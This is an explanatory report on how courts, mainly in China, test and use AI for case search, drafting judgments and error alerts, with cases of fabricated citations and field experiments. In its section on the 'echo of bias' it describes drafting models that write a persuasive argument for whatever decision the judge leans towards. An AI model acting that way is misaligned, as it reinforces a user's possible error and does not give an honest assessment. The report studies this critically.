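The scores also don't measure whether the results include conflicting decisions. If there are ten relevant cases, and the lender won five and the borrower won five, a search that returns only the lender's five wins has perfect precision. The judge would think a disputed question was settled. Recall would be only 50%, but it would also be 50% if the lender had won the missing five.

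A test based on citations can count a precedent as a correct answer even after a higher court has overruled it, because the label records only that somebody once cited it. When four Chinese guiding cases were withdrawn in August 2026, for example, every label that pointed to them became misleading. Recognising that a case has lost its authority is a separate skill from finding it. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether language models can tell how a later case treated an earlier one, such as by criticising or questioning it. The test has 329 pairs and leaves out those on which reasonable lawyers might disagree, so it probably understates the difficulty.

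Rare cases are mostly missing from the tests. The 50 charges in LeCaRDv2 cover 96.7% of Chinese criminal cases. The remaining 3.3% would have been about 50,000 of the criminal cases courts closed in 2025, and a judge needs help most with a charge she has never tried. Test builders give less attention to civil disputes, though these are far more numerous. An older Chinese test covers private loans like Chen's, but it only checks whether a system can tell which of two cases is closer to a third. Li and colleagues consider this far from what a court needs.

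### A test on a court's own searches

Chinese courts could build a better test from the search records that judges have had to keep since 2020. These records are an excellent source of realistic queries, but they can't serve as the answer key, because a judge may stop searching after finding a similar case at one level.

A court could draw 120 past searches: 60 at random, 30 from rare kinds of dispute, and 30 from cases in which a higher court later changed the judgment. For each one, staff would rebuild the query from the file as it stood on the day of the search, with the complaint and any defence but without the court's findings. They would also remove every judgment and citation dated after that day from the collection, which requires reliable decision dates. When Cho and colleagues tried to exclude later cases using years a program had extracted from the text, they lost many correct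 answers because 12.7% of the cited cases among their candidates seemed to be newer than the judgment citing them.

The court would then run its current system, any proposed replacement and plain BM25, and ask an experienced judge to search by hand. The top results from each, plus the cases the original judge found or the parties cited, would form a pool of perhaps 20 cases per search. Two judges from another court would read these cases in random order, without knowing which method had found which. They would record who won each case, whether it matches on facts, disputed issue and law, whether it was still good authority on the day of the search, and whether they would expect a judgment to discuss it. At six minutes a case, this would take four people three weeks, or 480 hours in total. Where the two judges disagree, the court should keep both answers.

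Some relevant cases will escape every method, but the court can estimate how many by comparing two searches. If the judge finds ten relevant cases and the program finds twelve, with eight in common, then 14 are known and the estimated total is 10 × 12 / 8 = 15. The true number is probably higher, because people and programs both tend to find the obvious cases.

Besides precision in the first five results, the court should count three kinds of failed search: searches that miss a case the readers expected the judgment to discuss, searches that show only one side of a real conflict, and searches that return a withdrawn or overruled case without a warning. It should set aside a third of the searches and use them only once, for the final comparison. Cho and colleagues admit that they compared many settings on the same 401 queries, which exaggerates the quality of the best-scoring one.

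Even so, the estimates will be rough. If six of the 60 random searches fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 5% and 20%. For rare disputes the uncertainty is much greater. A program that fails 45% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of completing five searches without a failure, so five good results on an unusual type of case are no reason to stop searching by hand.

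## Using similar cases and AI drafts to decide a case

Even a thorough search gives the judge in Ms Chen's suit only a short list of earlier judgments. The judge still has to read them, check that they exist and still stand, compare them with the current case, decide whether to follow them, and explain that choice. Courts now have software for each of these steps, including a program that drafts the reasons.

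### From search result to reasons

Suppose the list includes case B, in which a borrower who had signed a note won because the money was a gambling stake. Most search programs first show a summary or a highlighted passage, and either can mislead. A sentence such as "the plaintiff knew that the money was for gambling" may come from the part of the judgment that retells the borrower's defence. A borrower may also have won because the lender sued too late, in which case the judgment doesn't help with gambling even if the parties argued about it. The judge therefore has to find the passage in the full text and check whether the court itself made the finding.

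She then checks that the case exists. She can confirm a case from the People's Court Case Library in seconds. If a litigant or a chatbot supplied the case, she has to look it up by number, and the courts' internal database covers only judgments finalised since 2021. She also has to check whether the case was appealed or retried or, if it is a guiding case, withdrawn.

Comparing the cases is harder. In both case B and Chen's case the money came back the same night, but the court in case B had a police record, while Chen's judge has messages about a game instead. Case B shows that its evidence was enough for the borrower to win, but not that weaker evidence like Mr Zhou's would have failed. To learn that, the judge needs a case in which the borrower proved the same-night return, had no police record, and lost. A language model can list the differences between two judgments, but it will probably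 list the sums and dates along with the police record, and the judge still has to work out which differences matter.

The legal rule helps the judge do that, because it depends on whether Chen knew what the money was for. If the messages and the same-night return prove that Chen knew, the judge can follow case B and explain that the messages take the place of the police record. If they don't, the judge can distinguish case B, which means declining to follow it because of a difference that matters. Either way, she should explain her decision in the judgment, and she must do so if a party relied on a guiding case or a Library case.

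Judges don't always apply the law correctly. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented car-accident case with a legally correct answer, and the judges reached it 52% of the time. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT, which reached the correct answer every time. Neither the judges nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Judge AI* (2026), found that a model followed precedent more closely than judges did. A group of law students did too, so following precedent closely probably isn't enough to qualify a model to judge.

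A model is therefore a good way to check whether a judge has overlooked a rule. The researchers fixed the facts in advance, so their experiments are less relevant to a suit like Chen's, where the rule is clear and the parties disagree about what happened.

### Invented authorities in court decisions

Checking that a case exists used to be a formality. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a US district judge, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed to the law four phrases it doesn't contain, and cited statements by four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state pointed out errors two days later. The court called the mistakes clerical,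 removed the original order from public view and replaced it with a corrected version under the same date. The corrected version still cited a case that didn't exist.

Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, which then reached the public file without the usual review. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court set aside his later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction. The district court seems to have fixed the errors it knew about without checking the other citations, which is a poor way to correct a language model's text because the errors can be anywhere.

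Lawyers also bring made-up cases and testimony into court. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. India's former chief justice, D.Y. Chandrachud, said in November 2026 that courts had encountered nonexistent judgments and invented passages attributed to real ones, as Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) reports.

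A search by case number exposes a nonexistent judgment. To catch an invented passage from a real judgment, a program must also search the judgment for the quoted words, and to catch invented testimony, someone has to search the trial record. Where the court has the texts, an ordinary exact search does all of this reliably without a language model. But it can't show whether a real quotation supports the point. The appeals court in the Mississippi case also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, an error that an exact search would miss.

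Courts usually rely on the other side to expose errors, as the state did in Mississippi. That safeguard is weak if neither side has checked its own work. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI for their arguments. In loan suits, the borrower often doesn't appear, so there is no opposing side to expose errors.

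India's Supreme Court has been stricter than the American courts. According to *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026), it held in July 2026 that a judgment based on invented precedents is void and that relying on them is a serious lapse by the judge. The ruling gives everyone a strong reason to check citations, but a litigant could lose a judgment that was right on other grounds.

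Some American judges try to prevent the problem by restricting their staff. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that most of the judges surveyed had used AI and that their rules differ. One judge lets clerks use AI only for research on Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Such a rule might have stopped Wingate's clerk, but it would not cover draft orders from lawyers. Courts therefore also need to check every citation in the final text, whoever wrote it.

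### The Shenzhen courts' system

In Shenzhen, a city of 17 million people, judges get their drafts from the courts' own system. The intermediate court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and assigned 11 judges to it full time. The system went live on 28 June 2024. According to Yicai, the developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on judgments, statutes, legal scholarship, administrative regulations, answers from the national question-and-answer service for judges, and judicial interpretations, which are the Supreme People's Court's binding explanations of the law. At launch, the training data totaled about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was about as large as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The developers have upgraded it several times since.

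The system has three main functions. It summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues from the complaint, the defence and the evidence. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court considers especially useful for less experienced judges. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasons, and the judge revises them and completes the judgment. In Chen's suit, it might identify the purpose of the loan as the main issue and suggest asking how the money reached Chen's partner the same night. If the judge then decided for Chen, it would draft the reasons for a judgment in her favour.

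In 2026 the courts added an agent, a program that plans its own steps to answer a judge's question from the case file. SRIBD, a Shenzhen research institute, worked with the intermediate court and Tsinghua University on guidelines for such agents. The guidelines forbid anyone to disable the agents' permission controls or audit trails.

The judge decides before the model writes because the judge is responsible for the result. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, expect this order to last however good AI becomes. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Yicai that it would hold for at least ten years, partly because AI can't yet assess evidence. That reason looks weak, given how quickly models have improved. Responsibility is a better reason because it doesn't depend on what a model can do.

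However, the rule that the judge decides first covers only the drafting of reasons. The summary, the disputed issues and the suggested questions all come earlier. If the summary left out the messages about the card game, Chen's judge could at first see the case as an ordinary loan. A judge who wants an independent first view therefore has to read the complaint and the defence before the summary.

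Liu thinks the risk of invented content is already very low, because the system looks up the law in official databases before it writes. But retrieving an article accurately doesn't ensure that it fits the facts. Liu also says the model has less to get wrong because Chinese judgments can't cite past cases in their reasons. That is an overstatement, because courts have a duty to respond to guiding cases and Library cases.

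### Caseloads and rollout

By June 2026 the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, at first civil and commercial, and later also criminal and administrative. It covers 85 procedures, from filing to drafting, so the total isn't a count of judgments whose reasons it wrote. The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform. After a trial in 23 courts, all courts are due to get them.

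Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to court figures reported by Zheng (2026) in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The national average was 354 cases per judge in 2024, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported that the court's AI system had cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes.

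These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI, because the court has no comparison group and the number of cases per judge also depends on how many suits people file and how simple they are. Judges who handle small loans told Liu they had little use for the system, because their cases need no complex reasoning. Since such cases make up a large share of the work in many courts, AI-drafted reasons may explain less of the increase than faster filing and paperwork. The caseload also limits how carefully judges can check the drafts. At 744 cases a year, a judge closes about three every working day, which leaves under three hours for each, including any hearing.

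### The "echo of bias"

Liu interviewed about twenty judges and developers in Shenzhen between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them. Many judges resisted the system at first, but most began to use it often after trying it. An experienced judge of company disputes valued its memory, since even careful notes on a complicated case can miss a detail. Others found it of little use in very simple or very complex cases, though some judges who handle complex company suits did use it to draft reasons. One court vice-president worried that judges who are good with AI would pull further ahead of the rest. The interviews show how judges work with the system, but they come from one city in the system's first months, and some interviewees had built it.

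Liu's main worry is what he and other researchers call the "echo of bias". The system always gives the judge a well-structured argument for the preliminary decision. As Liu said in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want." If the preliminary decision is wrong, the argument may strengthen the judge's belief in it. A judge who writes the reasons unaided may find that they don't support the decision, and change it.

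In Chen's case, the model will write good paragraphs about the signed note and Zhou's lack of a police record if the judge leans towards Chen, and equally good ones about the messages and the money that came back the same night if the judge leans towards Zhou. The quality of the draft is therefore no evidence that the decision is right, although it may feel like evidence to the reader. Better models would make the problem worse, because their arguments for a wrong decision would be harder to fault.

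The effect may not be large. Judges' assistants drafted reasons for decisions long before AI, so a judge without the system may not be writing alone either. A clear draft can also help a judge notice a gap she would have missed in her own notes. Liu and Li tested the hypothesis in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence, and Liu told Yicai that it still lacks sufficient support.

Outsiders will struggle to detect the effect in published judgments. The title of a 2026 paper by Liu and Huijun Jia, listed on the University of Hong Kong's page *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, describes AI-written judicial reasoning as "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". Courts may therefore have a reason not to disclose which judgments began as AI drafts. In a recent survey, fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

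### Experiments on suggestions to judges

Research on anchoring gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked 52 German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in an invented case after rolling a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Participants who rolled 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. If an obviously meaningless number has that effect, a number from a court's own software could easily have one too.

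Field evidence on software that advises judges is more reassuring. Most of it concerns American risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found at most modest effects on decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rate of wrongly predicted reoffending did not differ significantly from that of judges who saw no score. In a laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. After Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, its influence on judges fell over time.

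A review of 22 observational studies found larger effects. With a risk score, the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some judges are also better than others at deciding when to override an algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they considered relevant facts it lacked, such as violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

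The results on risk scores only partly carry over to AI drafts. A judge can ignore a risk score and still write the same decision, but a judge who ignores a draft has to write the reasons from scratch. Judges also see the scores before they decide, while in Shenzhen the draft comes afterwards, so judges there may stop questioning their own first view.

The largest experiment with generative AI took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, an assistant the researchers had built with the judiciary, and training to use it. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third, of 182, received only the course. JudgeGPT combined a GPT-4 model with a BM25 search of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, and it cited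 its sources in footnotes that judges could open.

Judges given the specific training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those given the general course sent only about 25 more. The training also moved judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

The researchers then compared districts and found that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, where about a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. This is the best evidence so far that AI help can speed up courts, but the effect looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 30% more cases while sending the tool roughly five prompts a week. The comparison also has only one year of data after the rollout.

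The evidence on quality is weaker. The researchers collected about 4,000 judgments through the courses and had GPT compare each judge's earlier and later work. GPT rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, against 42% for the control group. It may give higher ratings to text that a GPT model helped to write, but two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers found no sign of more biased language about women or religion. They can't yet say whether higher courts reverse more of these judgments, because appeals in Pakistan take years.

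India has more than 56 million pending cases and is running its own pilot. *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026) reports that a government agency has built a Legal Research Analysis Assistant, which was in pilot testing in July 2026 along with a tool for dictating and translating judgments. The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees for future court technology, including AI. The law minister's written reply to parliament described the tools' functions but gave no results. India could learn much more from the pilot if it chose the first users at random, as Pakistan did.

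None of these studies tests the echo of bias directly. An experiment could do so using old cases in which a retrial later exposed an error. Researchers would ask judges for a first view, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would write reasons unaided, another would revise a draft that supports their view, and the last would receive a draft for each outcome. The researchers would count how often judges who started with the wrong answer abandoned it. If 20% did so unaided and 10% with a one-sided draft, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 wrong first views in each group. If a third of first views were wrong, the experiment would need 1,800 decisions in total, or two each from 900 of Shenzhen's 1,173 judges. Shenzhen's courts could also start giving judges drafts for both outcomes now, since a second draft takes little effort to produce and shows the judge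 the best case against her first view.

### Showing judges a range of past sentences

Anchoring matters most in criminal sentencing, where the judge has to choose a number. Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases recommends similar cases and predicts a sentence, according to the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). Other court systems show judges how past sentences were distributed and leave the choice to them.

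The Judicial Commission of New South Wales, an Australian state, has run such a database for more than three decades. A judge selects an offence and sees how often courts imposed each penalty, then narrows the results by factors such as a guilty plea or earlier convictions. Since 2009, lay people in Japan have decided serious criminal cases together with professional judges, and the Supreme Court built a similar system for these trials. The judges and lay people see a chart of past sentences in cases with the same main features, such as the weapon and the harm done. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, lets the public filter past sentences in the same way. It also offers a tool that calculates a single suggested sentence from the factors a user enters.

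A range of past sentences is useful only if the cases in it are alike. Suppose a database holds 100 sentences for a type of fraud. Sixty offenders had repaid their victims and received about 12 months, and the other 40 had not and received about 30 months. The average is about 19 months, a sentence that hardly any court imposed. A judge who can filter by repayment will see the two groups, but the average alone would be a misleading anchor for either.

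Courts differ on how much weight to give the range of past sentences. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), the High Court of Australia held that a record of past sentences shows what courts have done, but not that the range is correct or that its ends mark the limits of a proper sentence. Japan's Supreme Court gave past practice more weight in 2014, when it reviewed the case of two parents who had each received 15 years for a child's death from abuse, although prosecutors had asked for 10. It cut the sentences to 10 and 8 years because the trial court had given no specific, convincing reasons for departing so far from the usual range. The Australian rule is safer where past sentences may be wrong, while the Japanese one better protects defendants from an unusually harsh panel.

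The best-known evidence that guidance reduces disparity comes from rules that bind judges more tightly than a database does. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) studied the then-mandatory US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, afterwards.

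There is no comparable evidence on whether China's similar-case search or sentencing tools have narrowed differences between judges. Field research there has mostly measured efficiency. For example, *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025) compared courts before and after they introduced automatic transcription and trials without a clerk, and found faster and more effective trials. To measure disparity, researchers would need courts that assign cases to judges at random, so that differences in sentences reflect the judges and not their cases. They would also need sentences from before and after courts adopted the tool, including unpublished ones.

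Sentences can become more consistent without becoming better. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models from three companies with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average, a cautious substitute for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. If the judges as a group were too lenient or too harsh, a model that matched their average would repeat the error in every case.

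## Evaluating the quality of judgments

Similarity to past decisions is a poor test of whether a judgment is right. The judgment in Ms Li's loan suit named the parties correctly, answered Mr Wang's defence, cited law in force, and may well have matched the practice of other judges in the same court. But it credited Wang's part-payment wrongly, and a program could find that mistake only by recalculating the debt. Courts that evaluate judgments therefore combine several kinds of check, and software can perform some of them much more reliably than others.

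### Form, law, procedure and consistency

Checking a judgment's form means looking for gaps and unclear wording in its text. The order may leave a claim undecided, or it may be unenforceable because it requires the losing party to "restore the original state" without specifying what to do.

A legal check compares a judgment's citations and result with the statutes, and it has to account for dates. The Civil Code replaced China's older contract and property laws on 1 January 2021, but courts generally still apply the old law to earlier events, so a program that flags every old citation will often be wrong. Dates also matter when checking whether a court overlooked a repeat offender. Chinese law requires a heavier sentence if someone who has served a prison term commits another crime deserving prison within five years, except for negligent crimes and offenders under 18. Software can compare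 the dates and ages, but a judge has to decide whether the new crime deserves prison.

Procedural checks use the dates and names in the court's case-management system and hardly need the judgment itself. Consistency checks compare a case's outcome with the outcomes of similar cases.

| Check | Example from Shanghai | What a rule can settle | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An order to sell pledged property omits what happens to the proceeds | Whether the passage is there | Whether the reasons answer the defence |
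| Law | A judgment cites a law that the Civil Code replaced | Whether the law applied on the relevant date | Whether the article fits the facts |
| Procedure | A court hears a case without a lawful panel | Deadlines and number of judges | Whether the flaw affected the result |
| Consistency | A fine for fraud is far from the usual one | The size of the difference | Whether the difference is justified |

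### Shanghai's error alerts

Shanghai's courts want software to run such checks as cases proceed. Their tender for supervision software, a companion to the one for similar-case search, requires the contractor to build 244 "scenario models", small programs that each look for one kind of mistake or irregularity in court work. It lists 110 under trial management, 76 under proper procedure, 49 under the wording of documents and 9 under disputes that pass from one proceeding to another without a result. Another 39 models use court data to advise or inform other public bodies. The system is due to pass acceptance by 31 December 2026, after a trial run of at least a month.

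Each model looks for a specific defect. One finds criminal judgments that overlook a repeat offender, and another finds civil and commercial judgments that wrongly cite the old law. Others look for a missing notice of the right to appeal, an unlawful panel, a late ruling on freezing a party's assets, or a judgment that omits the defence lawyer's opinion. One checks whether a criminal judgment responds to a cited guiding case, a duty that courts had mostly ignored in the judgments Xu studied. The tender's performance requirements cover response time (within five seconds) and the number of users, but not accuracy.

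The tender sets five common trigger points for one large group of models: filing, assignment to a judge, scheduling of the hearing, finalising the document and closing the case. Alerts go to the filing staff at filing, and later to the judge in charge and the judge's assistant. The person chiefly responsible can get a pop-up, while the presiding judge, the other panel members and the clerk see a static notice. Finalising the document is the best moment for most checks, because the judge can still correct the text before the parties receive it. After that, a correction takes a further ruling or an appeal.

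The system sends silent or forced alerts, depending on how risky the error is. If judges leave a low-risk model's alerts unanswered for a long time, the system can switch that model to forced alerts for a limited period. Judges rate each alert as helpful or unhelpful and can add details, such as that they have checked and corrected the text. When several models send alerts about one case, the system ranks the alerts by how often judges have found each model helpful. It also calculates what share of the unhelpful ratings came from courts that hadn't built the model. This is a sensible precaution, because a court may rate its own model more generously.

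The helpful rate is the number of helpful ratings divided by the total number of ratings. If a model sends 100 alerts and judges rate 40 of them, 30 as helpful, its helpful rate is 75%, even though judges rated only 30% of all the alerts helpful. Requiring judges to respond to alerts produces more ratings, but a judge who just wants to close the window may click either button. The ratings also don't cover errors the model missed, because it sent no alerts for them.

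A program in the case-handling tender can also hold back a document before the court serves it on the parties. If the wording check finds a problem, the program suggests a correction, which the judge can accept or ignore. The program serves the document anyway if the judge does nothing for 24 hours or if the check gives no result within two hours. These time limits stop faulty software from blocking a case, but they are the same for every kind of problem, including a missing order to pay, which the judge should have to answer before anyone receives the judgment.

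### How a deviation alert works

Chinese judges once needed a superior's approval before they could issue a judgment. The Supreme People's Court abolished this requirement because it exposed judges to interference, but then worried that they would decide similar cases differently. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* in The Diplomat explains that the Court turned to consistency with similar cases as another way to supervise judges. Some courts developed an "abnormal judgment warning" that went automatically to a judge's superiors when a judgment differed greatly from similar ones, mainly in criminal sentencing. Judges complained that the cases the software suggested were not similar enough, which is a serious weakness in any system that measures deviation from them.

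The case-handling tender includes 11 consistency models for criminal cases. Five cover fines for fraud, concealing the proceeds of crime, dangerous driving, tax offences and three drug offences. Two cover probation, which in China means suspending a prison term, for intentional injury and for crimes committed in public office. The rest cover matters such as the purity of new drugs. The supervision tender merges existing models for fines, including those for theft, bribery and financial fraud, so that each case is screened once instead of several times.

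The tenders don't give a formula, but the simplest kind of deviation alert measures how far a result lies from the average:

*z* = (result − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. A court might send an alert when *z* is above 2 or below −2.

In the previous section's invented fraud database, 60 offenders who repaid their victims received about 12 months and 40 who did not received about 30. Suppose sentences within each group have a standard deviation of 2 months. Across all 100 cases, the average sentence is 19.2 months and the standard deviation is about 9, so only sentences below about one month or above 37 trigger an alert. An offender who repaid the victim but received 30 months has a *z* of 1.2, which triggers no alert. Compared only with others who repaid, the same offender has a *z* of 9.

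The comparison group therefore matters much more than the cut-off. Splitting the cases by the sum stolen, earlier convictions and age makes the cases in each group more alike, but soon leaves only five per group, so one unusual sentence can shift the average a lot. A statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor from all the cases avoids this problem, though it still can't account for factors that nobody recorded.

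It is hard to evaluate a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant probation, from a single case. If 70% of comparable offenders get probation, one refusal is not unusual. But if a judge refuses it in 18 of 20 such cases, when about six refusals would be expected, the decisions deserve a closer look, although that judge may hear more serious cases.

An unusual result may also be right because the facts are unusual. In the invented collection of 2,000 loan judgments, lenders won 95%, so a judgment for Mr Zhou, who says his loan was a gambling stake, would stand out however good his evidence. A change in the law also makes correct judgments stand out, because the first ones under the new rule differ from the old ones. When a mistake is common, such as the one about part-payments in Li's suit, the alert goes to the judge who gets it right.

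If the data are bell-shaped, an alert that flags results more than two standard deviations from the average will flag about 5% of cases, even if every result is correct. The alert should therefore show the judge the comparison group and its size, and prompt the judge to consider whether a relevant difference between the case and the group explains the result.

Shanghai's courts also plan to have their case-handling software compare the results when cases with the same cause of action and the same parties go to different judges. This comparison is easier to trust because differences in the facts are less likely to explain different results. For example, if one landlord sues forty tenants under the same lease and the judges disagree about what a clause means, the facts are unlikely to be the reason.

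### Why most alerts can be wrong

A check that catches 90% of defective judgments can still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 judgments are defective and the check wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 90 defective judgments and 495 sound ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

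Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are right, because there are 99 times as many sound judgments as defective ones.

The check may still be worth running. At ten minutes an alert, staff would spend about 98 hours to find 90 defects, while reading all 10,000 judgments at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours. But judges who see five or six false alarms for every real one may stop reading the alerts. Catching every defect would raise the share of correct alerts only from about 15% to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Exact rules about dates and missing passages can achieve a 1% false alarm rate, but a consistency check probably can't.

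Running many models makes false alarms more likely. If 20 models apply to a judgment and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of sound judgments will get at least one. Merging related models, as Shanghai plans to do, reduces repeated messages about the same point, but the merged alerts can still be wrong.

The ten missed defects are hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 500 judgments without alerts would contain about half a defect on average, so staff would probably find none and might conclude that the check misses nothing. Testing the check on copies of old judgments with known errors added takes less work, and a court could do this for every model before judges see any alerts.

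### Reversal rates and other court indicators

Courts also evaluate judges and whole courts, often by the share of judgments that a higher court changes. A court can lower this reversal rate without improving its judgments. Suppose higher courts change 10 of a court's 1,000 judgments, a rate of 1%, and five of those 10 came from a group of 50 difficult cases. If the judges had pressed the parties in those 50 cases to settle through mediation, nobody could have appealed the settlements, and the rate would have been about 0.5%.

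The legal scholar Carl Minzner described in 2009 how Chinese courts that disciplined judges for reversed decisions gave them a reason to ask the higher court for advice before deciding. A party who then appealed went to a court that had already given its opinion on the case. The Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, warned in 2014 against evaluating judges by reversal rates unless the reversals clearly show that the judge lacks knowledge of law or procedure.

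A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first judge made a mistake. If Wang found a receipt for his 10,000 yuan in cash and produced it on appeal, the higher court would reduce the debt, although the first judge had decided correctly on the evidence available. This is common enough to distort the figures. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 pairs of Chinese civil judgments at first instance and on appeal, and 4,519 of the appeals involved new information, usually evidence.

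The parties also choose which judgments to contest. France's Cour de cassation rejected the appeal in 67.5% of its civil rulings from 2016 to 2025, according to *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026). The remaining third is not the error rate of French courts, because most judgments never reach the Cour. The paper's dataset is a better model for evaluation than a single rate because it pairs 121,536 legal complaints with the reasons the Cour gave in response and sorts them by the categories of French legal doctrine. A lower court could use it to learn which kinds of argument succeed against its decisions.

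Shanghai's courts will use their case-handling software to calculate how long a party's dispute takes from the first proceeding to the last, and how many proceedings it involves. These measures are close to what litigants care about. But an appeal that corrects an error also adds a proceeding, which makes the figures worse.

The supervision tender also includes a "red flower" list of the best courts, departments and models. The accompanying reports count how many models each court has built, how many other courts have adopted, and how many run inside the case-handling system. A court can raise these counts by building more models, whether or not its judgments improve, and several narrow models add more than a single broad one. The tender provides for merging overlapping models and spotting duplicate proposals. The overlap may come from this incentive or from many courts developing software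 at once. The number of confirmed errors a court prevented would be a better basis for ranking, though harder to measure.

### Language models as evaluators

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors to test whether language models can review judgments. The researchers built a dataset of 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments and altered some by hand to include a wrong or missing charge, a prison term outside the legal limits or out of line with the sentencing factors, or a fine outside the legal limits. They then asked 14 models whether each judgment contained an error, what kind it was and how to correct it.

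The best model was correct on detection for 92% of the judgments, while the best result on correction was 74%. GPT-5.1 scored 86% on detection and 51% on correction. Two models built for Chinese law scored 48% and 26% on detection, far below most general models. A language model is therefore more useful for pointing a judge to a suspicious passage than for rewriting it.

These scores overstate how useful the models would be in a court. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was nearly the best at detection, averaged 90% across sound and defective judgments. If it did equally well on both, then given 10,000 judgments, 100 of them defective, it would flag 1,080, of which 90 (8%) would be defective. The planted errors are also visible in the text of the judgment. The judgment that wrongly convicted Che of murder could have passed such a test, because it contained only the court's account of the evidence.

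Predicting real reversals is harder. Huang and colleagues gave 20 models a first-instance judgment and the appeal claims and asked them to predict whether the appeal court would reverse the judgment and why. The best F1 was 44.6% for appeals without new information and 57.4% for appeals with it, but in the second group the models also received the appeal court's description of the facts. A real reviewer would have only the file, not this description. The court wrote it as part of its decision, so it may hint at the result, which would be label leakage.

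Training on the task helped more than model size. A very small version of Qwen3, trained on 80% of the pairs, reached 56.1% without new information, ahead of every large model that had not been trained on them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. But the researchers made half of their cases reversals. Reversals would be much rarer among the ordinary judgments a court screened, so it would get more false alarms.

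Judgments with a known appeal result are also a narrow sample. *AppellateGen* (2026) started with 4.7 million Chinese judgments from 2021 to 2024 and ended with 7,351 usable pairs of first-instance and appeal judgments, about one for every 640 documents. Most cases end without an appeal, many appeals end in mediation or withdrawal, and the researchers discarded pairs they couldn't match reliably. A model trained on such pairs learns what went wrong in disputes that someone could afford to appeal, but little about small loan suits in which the borrower never appeared.

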